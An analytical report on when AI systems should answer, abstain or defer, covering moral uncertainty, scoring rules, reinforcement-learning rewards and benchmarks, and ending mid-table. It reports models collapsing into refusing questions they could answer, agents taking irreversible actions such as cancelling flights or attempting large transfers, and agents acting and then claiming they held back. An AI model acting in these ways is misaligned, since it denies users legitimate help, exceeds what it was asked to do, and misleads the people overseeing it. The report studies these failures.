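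- It is momentous: the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high, and the decision is irreversible. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

James argues that when an option is genuine and the intellect can't decide it, people may and must let their "passional nature" (their hopes, fears and commitments) decide. Leaving the question open is also a decision, and it carries the same risk of missing the truth. A man who waits to propose until he is certain the marriage will be happy loses the woman as surely as if he had married somebody else.

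Believing truths and avoiding falsehoods are separate aims, and someone who cared only about the second could achieve it by believing nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. In the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L), Clifford would set the penalty L for a wrong belief very high, and James would set it lower. James adds that evidence can't determine how much to fear error, and the algebra behind the threshold doesn't determine L either.

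James and Clifford disagree less than their reputations suggest. James thinks waiting is nearly always right in science, where little depends on having a theory today. Clifford says that in many cases people have a duty to act on probabilities, even though the evidence doesn't justify belief. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on whether acting on a claim amounts to believing it. James comes close to equating them, since he measures belief by willingness to act. A system that works with degrees of confidence can easily separate the two. It can be 60% confident in a claim, act on it, and still treat the question as unsettled.

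### Acting today on an unsettled question

Suppose a dispatch system has one free ambulance and receives two emergency calls a few seconds apart. The first caller is 70 and the second is 20. Each will probably live if the ambulance comes and die if it doesn't, and there is no time to consult anyone. On one moral view, the ambulance should go to the 20-year-old, who has more years of life to lose. On another, their claims are equal whatever their age, and the ambulance should go to whoever called first.

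All three of James's conditions hold. Many thoughtful people take each view seriously. Waiting leaves both patients without help. Lives are at stake, and the system can choose only once and can't reverse the result. No action is neutral. Even "first caller first" does exactly what the equal-claims view recommends, so James is right that the system has to take a side in practice.

James's essay gives the system much less guidance on which side to take. James defends a right to believe at one's own risk, but here the risk falls on two patients. The system is then in the position of Clifford's shipowner, who risked other people's lives on a belief that suited him. Any leaning the system picked up in training is a poor basis for the choice.

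Clifford would let an AI system act without settling whether age should count. But one of his reasons for acting on probabilities is that the results provide evidence, and that reason fails here because knowing who survived won't show whether age should have counted.

James's remark about law courts is more useful. Courts have to decide on the best evidence available at the time, and a judge once told James that the great thing is to settle most cases on any acceptable principle and move on. An ambulance service can choose such a principle in advance, and the people who choose it have to defend it in public. The system then applies the principle, records that the case depended on it and that it is contested, and sends the record to the people who can change the principle. This lets the system act at once and defer the moral question until the principle is next reviewed.

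If there is no rule, the system could give each moral view some weight. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a method similar to an expected score. It rates each option under each moral view, weights the ratings by confidence in the views, and picks the option with the highest total. The method needs a common scale for the ratings, and moral views don't provide one. Suppose ordinary morality rates killing a person at −1,000 and letting one die at −1. A rival view holds that the two are equally bad, which could mean that both are −1,000 or that both are −1. Someone with 10% confidence in the rival view would rate letting a person die at about −101 on the first reading and −1 on the second. The dispatch system likewise has no common scale for comparing 50 lost years of life with the wrong of choosing by age.

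### What moral information is worth

Even without an agreed test, thinking longer can be worthwhile if it might change the choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the term "moral information" for anything, such as an argument or an experience, that should change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim. They calculate its value with the same formula used for other information.

The main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give. A malaria charity would produce one extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. A campaign against cages would lead farms to raise 3,800 hens without cages for every $100. She is 99% confident that raising hens without cages has no moral value and 1% confident that each uncaged hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If the 1% view is right, the campaign is worth 3.8 million years. Its expected value is 38,000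 years, so the malaria charity is the better choice for now.

Suppose she could learn for certain which view is right. There is a 99% chance that she would still fund the malaria charity, in which case the information would gain her nothing, and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 1% of 3.7 million years, or 37,000 years. Buying that many years through the malaria charity would cost $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount for the information before she gives anything away.

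Nobody can offer her certainty, but she could find out which view the philosophical literature favours. The value of doing so depends on how often the literature is right about such matters:

| How often the literature is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her confidence in the hens' value if it does | Worth of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
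| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | Nothing |

The campaign is the better choice only if she is at least 2.6% confident that the hens matter. A source that is right less than about 73% of the time can't make her that confident, so it is worth nothing to her, like the 55% test of the doubtful claim. Oddly, in the 90% row, she should fund the campaign if the literature favours the hens, even though she would still be about 92% confident that it does no good. This is because the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the charity if the hens do matter.

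Another example in the book is a student called Sophie, who could become a lawyer and support her family or work for a charity and save strangers' lives. With the confidence levels the book gives her, she should be willing to spend just over 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if she would then know for certain how much more her family should count. The book doesn't advise her to study that long. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years, which is a reason to stop earlier.

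The confidence levels in both examples are invented, and the results are very sensitive to them. If the head of the foundation began with 0.1% confidence in the hens instead of 1%, perfect information would be worth $370,000, and a source that is right 90% of the time would be worth nothing.

The reliability figure is even harder to get. A laboratory can learn that a blood test is right 90% of the time by trying it on patients whose condition is already known. Philosophical argument can't be tested this way, because no moral questions have certified answers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest using a person's own history: how long she has studied ethics, how often her view has changed, and how much those changes affected her decisions. They also consider an objection they credit to Christian Tarsney, that frequent changes may show overconfidence rather than learning. They grant that people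 often react too strongly to new arguments, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make people change their minds too little. A language model's history would be even harder to interpret, because its verdict can change when somebody rewords the question.

Methods for guaranteeing an error rate don't carry over to ethics, because they all need held-out questions with known answers. A designer who wants a system to stop deliberating about a moral question at a sensible point has to choose a limit on time or computing, and can't derive that limit precisely from the expected gain of further deliberation.

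### Division, probability and reticence

Suppose a user asks a system whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. If the system doesn't answer yes or no, it can respond in several ways that sound alike.

- It can report a division of opinion: people disagree, mainly about whether a patient's right to choose outweighs the risk of pressure on others.
- It can give a probability or a conditional answer. It might put 65% on yes, or answer that the law should allow it if safeguards can keep pressure rare and if a competent adult's choice comes first.
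- It can be reticent. It has a view and openly declines to share it.

A report that opinion is divided is a claim about people, which a survey can check. It doesn't show who is right, since people can be divided over a question that has a good answer. It also depends on whose opinions count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that a much higher proportion of philosophers than of the general public think it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. "Opinion is divided" is true of both groups but leaves out this difference.

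A system that answers a moral question with a probability takes a position of its own, but nobody can check whether the moral claims it rates at 65% are true 65% of the time. A conditional answer is easier to examine because the user can see whether the conclusion follows from the conditions, look up the factual condition, and decide about the moral one herself. For many contested questions, that makes it the most useful of these responses.

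Reticence is different from ignorance. A system has a view, as I use the term here, if it gives the same verdict whenever someone makes it choose, however they word the question. Such a system can honestly tell the user that it would rather not take a side, but not that it doesn't know what to think. Clifford condemned people who "suggest a lie" by their silence because they fear that the hearer isn't ready for the truth. Open reticence suggests nothing false, because the user learns that the system has a view and is withholding it.

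When an AI system gives a deliberately vague answer, the user can't tell why. The system might say "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" because it has found that experts are evenly split, because it has no settled view, or because it is hiding a firm one. The user may assume the system doesn't know and conclude that further inquiry is pointless.

Any of these responses becomes a deferral if the system also names something that could change its response, such as a forthcoming study of safeguards, and commits to looking at it.

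### What developers have published

Two large developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic replaced its document in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new "constitution" as replacing a simple list with an attempt to teach the model how to think and not only what to do. That approach suits contested topics, because no list can name every question on which people will disagree.

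OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The company says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

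In its summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be objective by default and to help users make their own best decisions, without steering them with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes rule headings including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Under these rules, a student who wants the best argument against assisted dying should get it, and one who asks an open question should get a balanced account. Another rule, "Do not lie", is hard to apply to vague answers because they may not contain any false sentences.

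OpenAI has also tried to measure political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the company tests whether a model acts as if it has personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic from one side. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The tests also concern what a model expresses, so a model could pass the test for personal opinions either because it has no political leaning or because it has a strong one that it doesn't express. The difference would matter to a user deciding how far to trust the model's summaries.

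### For and against reticence

The main argument for reticence is that so many people consult the same system. A newspaper columnist competes with other columnists, but a widely used model can give the same opinion to millions of people, each in a private conversation where nobody else replies.

Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about some question and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the view of a system that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more reliable, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. Their agreement also looks like strong evidence when it is really one opinion repeated 101 times. Clifford made a similar point about tradition: someone who accepts a statement from somebody else without testing it adds nothing to the evidence for it. (The example assumes that the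 question has a right answer. If it has none, the system's influence replaces many people's values with one set, and its accuracy is no defence.)

The other argument is that an AI system should respect people's own reasoning. A user deciding how to care for a dying parent has to live with the decision and explain it to her family. If she adopts the system's verdict, she may be unable to do either.

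The most familiar danger of reticence is false balance. If 95 of 100 specialists agree and the system gives each side one paragraph, the user will probably think the experts are evenly split. The system should report the proportions. It should also withhold judgment only on the part of the question that no test can settle. If good studies show how often patients come under pressure, the system should give the figure plainly, even though one side will dislike it.

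A system that withholds its moral judgments to stay neutral can also leave users without useful moral information. After comparing hundreds of arguments about assisted dying, for example, it may have noticed that a popular one rests on a confusion. Clifford thought it reasonable to believe a chemist about a reaction because other people can repeat the experiment and catch mistakes. A user can't check a machine's bare moral verdict in this way, but she can check an argument by looking for the flaw herself. The system can therefore point out the confusion and show its reasoning without saying how it would vote.

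## How scoring and training reward guessing or waiting

Whether a system answers, keeps quiet or waits depends a good deal on how its developers scored it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over 10,000 such questions, it will score about 27 points and give more than 9,900 false birthdays, while a model that always says "I don't know" will score zero.

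"I'll check the register and reply tomorrow" also gets no credit, because the grader reads only one response. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a model with search tools still gains by guessing whenever its search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, one of the nine, models repair real software, and a faulty repair scores the same as admitting that they could not find one. The exception is WildBench, where another model grades responses to real user chats from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair response with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

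A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect. In the last column, each mistake lowers the score by one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%. The original ranking mostly reflected o4-mini's greater willingness to guess. Developers use scores like these to choose between training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

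### Errors that begin in pretraining

Models start to make things up during pretraining, before anyone tests them. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word, produces errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. Apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, so a model that rarely produced errors would make a good classifier. But a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so no classifier can do well on birthdays that are missing from the training text, and the model must get some of them wrong.

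For facts that follow no pattern, the model's error rate also has a rough minimum, equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

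These results apply to models whose probabilities match the text they learned from, as pretraining tends to ensure. They don't make false answers inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to withhold an answer if its scoring rewards doing so.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing tests but print the scoring rules in each question, which they call an "open rubric". The rules can either take off L points for a mistake or give the equivalent reward for abstaining, t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, t is 0.75, and the expected scores are:

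| Confidence | Answering, if a mistake loses 3 | Abstaining | Answering, if a mistake earns 0 | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In both versions, abstaining has the higher expected score at 60% confidence, answering has the higher expected score at 90%, and the two are equal at 75%. The differences in expected score are four times as large in the penalty version, but only because the units differ. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because people can read the threshold directly from the reward.

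Many exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty. When a model isn't given the penalty, its result depends partly on luck. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 50% will outscore one that requires 90% under some penalties and score lower under others. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust its confidence threshold and do best under all of them.

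To see what difference this makes, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They ran it on all of SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models, all of which now have successors. In each cell, the first figure is without the check and the second is with it.

| Model | Right, no rules stated | Wrong, no rules stated | Score when told to guess | Score when told a mistake loses 1 |
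|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers from all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rules were stated, the check improved every score.

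The "told to guess" column is a slightly different experiment, though. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The check would also have improved scores under a one-point penalty that the models hadn't been told about. Scored that way, Gemini went from 0.43 to 0.52 with the check. Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under the one-point penalty when the question didn't mention it and 0.22 when it did. The models still answered too often when the penalties were higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

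Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model then has to work out the stakes for itself, which an open rubric doesn't test. Lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, give the example of a wrong birthday, which may be harmless in a casual chat but could be very harmful if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

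### Training a model to follow a risk level

A developer can also use such scores in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single model that would answer when its confidence was above whatever threshold t the user set.

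Wu and colleagues tried the obvious training method, and it failed. For each training question they drew a threshold t at random, told the model its value, and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The trained model withheld answers about as often whatever t was. It also withheld too many at t = 0, where a mistake loses no points, and often ended up less accurate than a model with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties probably contributed too, since a single mistake at t = 0.99 loses 99 points.

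Their second method takes the decision to abstain away from the model. The model always answers and states a confidence p, and software withholds the answer if p is below the user's t. The training reward is what the model would have earned on average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1. It simplifies to:

reward = 2pc − p²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when its stated confidence p equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60%, but only 0.27 by stating either 30% or 90%. A model that states its confidence accurately earns q² on average, so it also gains by getting more answers right.

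Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on maths problems and tested it on 100 very hard ones. In the table, AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column shows how often the software would make a good decision if it withheld every answer below 50% confidence. A good decision means releasing a right answer or withholding a wrong one.

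| Model | Accuracy if it always answers | AUROC | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 29% | 0.715 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for right answers | 36% | 0.786 | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for accurate confidence too | 40% | 0.902 | 78% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68% | 0.706 | 72% |

The small model was much worse at maths than GPT-5 but better at identifying which of its answers were right. Having less ability can make this kind of judgment easier. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that has learned no Māori can easily recognize that it can't answer a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

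Some of the skill carried over to a different subject. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 6% of answers right, the new training raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. The typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from about 82 percentage points to 46, which is still very large. A user who set t at 50% on factual questions would get many wrong answers.

### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

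Most other recent work still lets the model choose whether to abstain, and gives abstention its own reward. The usual starting point is TruthRL's three-way scheme, in which a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% for every question, and proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with difficulty. The reward is the expected loss the model avoids by abstaining minus the expected gain it gives up. If the model gets a question right in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Abstaining then earns 0.6 on a question the model gets right 20% of the time, and −0.6 on one it gets right 80% of the time.

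Under this formula, though, the threshold for answering is still 50%. Answering is worth 2p − 1 on average and abstaining is worth 1 − 2p, and these are equal only when p is one half. The new reward doubles the difference between the two choices but doesn't move the threshold. A designer who wants a threshold of 75% still has to raise the penalty for mistakes.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. Its method estimates beforehand how often the agent answers each training question correctly, and gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the agent rarely gets right. During training, it also adjusts that reward if the agent has begun to abstain too often or too seldom.

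It's unclear how much changing the reward for abstaining controls a model's behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that such changes hardly affected TruthRL's coverage.

### Training that teaches silence

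If abstaining has a higher expected score than answering on every question a system gets, its best policy is to always abstain. For example, when a mistake loses 3 points, a system whose confidence never goes above 70% should never answer. A designer who dislikes this result should change the penalty or improve the system.

Training can also make a model decline questions it would get right. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. The last column applies the three-way score to the results.

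| Training | Right | Withheld | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues present the third row as excessive caution, since the model withheld 83% of its answers and gave only a third as many right ones as the model in the second row. But the third-row model also scored best under the rule it was trained on. Their own method gave 14.4 points more right answers than that model and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so only about 43% of the extra answers were right, and a model with a 50% threshold should withhold such answers.

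A test on biomedical questions with Llama-3.1-8B makes the case for over-abstention better. The three-way reward cut right answers there from 55.8% to 39.0%, while Gao and colleagues' method kept them at 57.7%. Some 77% of its extra answers were right, well above the threshold. (These are comparisons between differently trained models, so the extra answers are only a rough guide to what the silent model could have done.)

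Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the way this kind of training compares responses. The model responds to each question several times, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only mistakes and abstentions. Abstentions always score higher in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. In one run, it ended up abstaining 100% of the time. Every response in a group then had the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from.

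Their method therefore begins by rewarding only right answers on half of the training questions. On the other half, and later on all the questions, it rewards abstaining only if none of the model's attempts at the question was right. If any was right, abstaining is scored the same as a wrong answer. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer, but it also pushes it to answer questions it gets right only occasionally. That may be why the model still gave wrong answers to 24.2% of the questions in the table.

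Training can also cause the opposite problem. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers on every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model no longer produced any to reward.

### Why silence spreads to easy questions

The clearest measurement of over-abstention comes from Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They penalized mistakes while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions where answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

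The hard questions caused the fall in the probability of answering easy ones. When Che and colleagues repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, that probability stayed at 100%.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability P and would be right with probability q. Its average score is P × m, where m = q − L(1 − q) is the expected gain from answering. Training adjusts an internal setting that controls P, and the strength of its push on that setting is:

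P(1 − P) × m

With L = 3 and q = 0.95, m is 0.8. The push towards answering is 0.2 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.0008 when it answers once in a thousand times. Training on hard questions lowers the setting, which easy questions partly share, so the model stops answering those too. By then, the push that should bring those answers back is close to zero. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should prevent this, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor also weakens the penalty's effect. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero during this process, so a chart of it looks like steady improvement.

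A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as fast and gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

They also found that training may not apply the penalty a designer chooses. Many training programs divide each group's scores by their spread. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the answer's score and leaves only its sign. A 9-point penalty then has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, and a designer who asked for a 90% threshold gets a 50% threshold.

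These results don't show that three-way rewards always fail. Che and colleagues built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its data probably didn't penalize answering everything. They also tested only one family of models, which had to commit to answering or abstaining in their first word.

Their remedy is close to Wu and colleagues' second method. The model answers every question in training and learns to report its confidence, and the threshold is applied only when people use it. With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They warn that if the reward depends only on how accurate the stated confidence is, a model that gets a question right 40% of the time can gain by getting it right less often, because a near-certain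 failure is easier to predict. The reward for right answers has to be large enough to outweigh this gain.

### Scoring the answer that comes later

All of these schemes score a final response, either an answer or an abstention. A system that defers has not yet given a final response, so a designer who wants to encourage deferral has to decide what to score.

Rewarding the deferral itself is a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and each "I need more time" earns 0.2 regardless of what follows. At 70% confidence, answering has an expected score of −0.2, so the system defers. If the question comes back every day, the system can earn another 0.2 each time by deferring again. After five deferrals it has earned as much as it would for a right answer, and after six it has earned more, so even a system that is certain of the answer scores highest by deferring forever.

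The alternative is to score the eventual answer and subtract points for the delay. The figures below are invented for illustration and use a penalty of 0.2 points a day.

| What the system does | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives a right answer now | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer now | −3 |
| Abstains now | 0 |
| Defers, then gives a right answer after one day | 0.8 |
| Defers, then gives a wrong answer after one day | −3.2 |
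| Defers, then abstains after one day | −0.2 |
| Defers and has not returned after five days | −1, and the question closes |

Deferring now earns nothing by itself, and never returning is worse than admitting defeat on any earlier day. Here are the expected scores in three situations, supposing that a decisive report either will or won't come out tomorrow:

| Situation | Answer now | Abstain now | Defer for a day |
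|---|---|---|---|
| 97% confident, report tomorrow | 0.88 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 60% confident, report tomorrow | −0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 60% confident, no report coming | −0.60 | 0 | −0.20 |

The best choices are to answer, to defer and to abstain, in that order. When the report is due, the system should answer at once only if it is more than 95% confident. A higher daily penalty for waiting would lower that threshold, so the designer should base the penalty on how much a day's delay harms the user.

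This scheme works only if someone can grade the later answer. That is easy when the question is about the cause of an oil spill, but nobody can grade an answer about whether a patient's age should count. The scheme could also have the problem that Gao and colleagues found. If a model never defers a question and returns to it during training, there is nothing to reward, so a developer may first have to show the model examples of doing so.

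## How well current systems time their deferrals

To time a deferral well, a system has to detect that it can't answer yet, hold back its answer, and stop gathering evidence when more won't help. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time. Models tend to be better at detecting a problem than at changing their behavior in response, although some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

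### Questions without a good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. Any response that withholds a definite answer counts as abstaining, so asking for the dog's weight scores the same as saying "I don't know".

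Results for the 20 models varied widely from set to set. The models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set about things nobody knows, but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. On average, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was hardly better at abstaining than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where this training helps most. For three of the four maths and science sets, the researchers had made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence of each, and s1.1 often invented the missing facts. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead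 of 512 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily, which fits the incentive to guess. Evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, somewhat supports this. The model got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewards answers a program can check.

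These models are now well behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Another language model classified which responses counted as abstaining, and it matched human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences in scores are unreliable. AbstentionBench also scores a single response, so it can't show whether a model would search before answering, which is often the best course for a question about recent events.

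### Factual recall

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A language model generated the questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. At the test's launch in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so most would have done better to abstain on every question.

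Scores have risen a lot since then. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 40, seven points above the previous leader, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. In October the company released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. On that version, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Scores on the public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized the public ones.

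The leaderboard also gives a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Combined with its score, that works out at about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that another 22% of its answers were wrong. If a mistake lost 3 points instead of 1, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. Claude would come out ahead only if a mistake lost less than about half a point. (This assumes that neither model would change its behavior if told the penalty.)

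Newer models aren't always better at abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original questions and found that accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so its score was unchanged. With a higher penalty for wrong answers, it would have scored lower than Fable 5.

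A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. On Artificial Analysis' original *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, with only about a billion parameters. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Argon was not among the three highest scorers, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Agents that should hold back

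A wrong answer to a factual question can usually be corrected, but an agent may do something irreversible before it discovers a problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and hold back from the other. For example, one request might name the patient whose record the agent should send, while the other leaves the name out. Holding back means taking none of the actions that would complete the task, and either declining openly or asking a question.

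A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act averages at most 25%. This table gives the average score of the 17 models for each kind of problem.

| Problem | Where the agent can see it | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | In the request | 51% |
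| The request has several meanings | In the request | 39% |
| The requirements contradict each other | In the request | 33% |
| The action is high-stakes and the user gives no sign of having considered the risk | In the request | 36% |
| The available tools can't do the job | In the list of tools | 67% |
| An essential tool keeps failing | After using tools | 56% |
| Pieces of evidence conflict | After using tools | 28% |
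| A risk emerges during the work | After using tools | 55% |

An agent could spot the problems in the top five rows before using any tools, but models handled them no better than the problems that appear only during the work. The kind of problem mattered more than when it became visible. Models were fairly good at recognizing that a tool was missing or broken, but poor at recognizing contradictions.

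Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which now have successors, had the best overall scores, at 59.5% and 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and the margin of error on each score is about 5.5 points. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have and held back from 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back from 79.0%. Across all the models, knowing whether a model could complete a task was almost no help in predicting whether it would hold back from that task's twin.

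Models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that required only a report. The option-value argument implies that they should need more certainty before an irreversible action. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three others tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

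In nearly 18% of cases where an agent should have held back, it took no forbidden action but also failed to decline or ask for anything. The user would wait without knowing what was missing. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then told the user it had held back.

### What agents do after a warning sign

When a problem appeared only during the work, Liu and colleagues found the first tool result that revealed it and checked what the agent did next.

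| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back | 62.6% |
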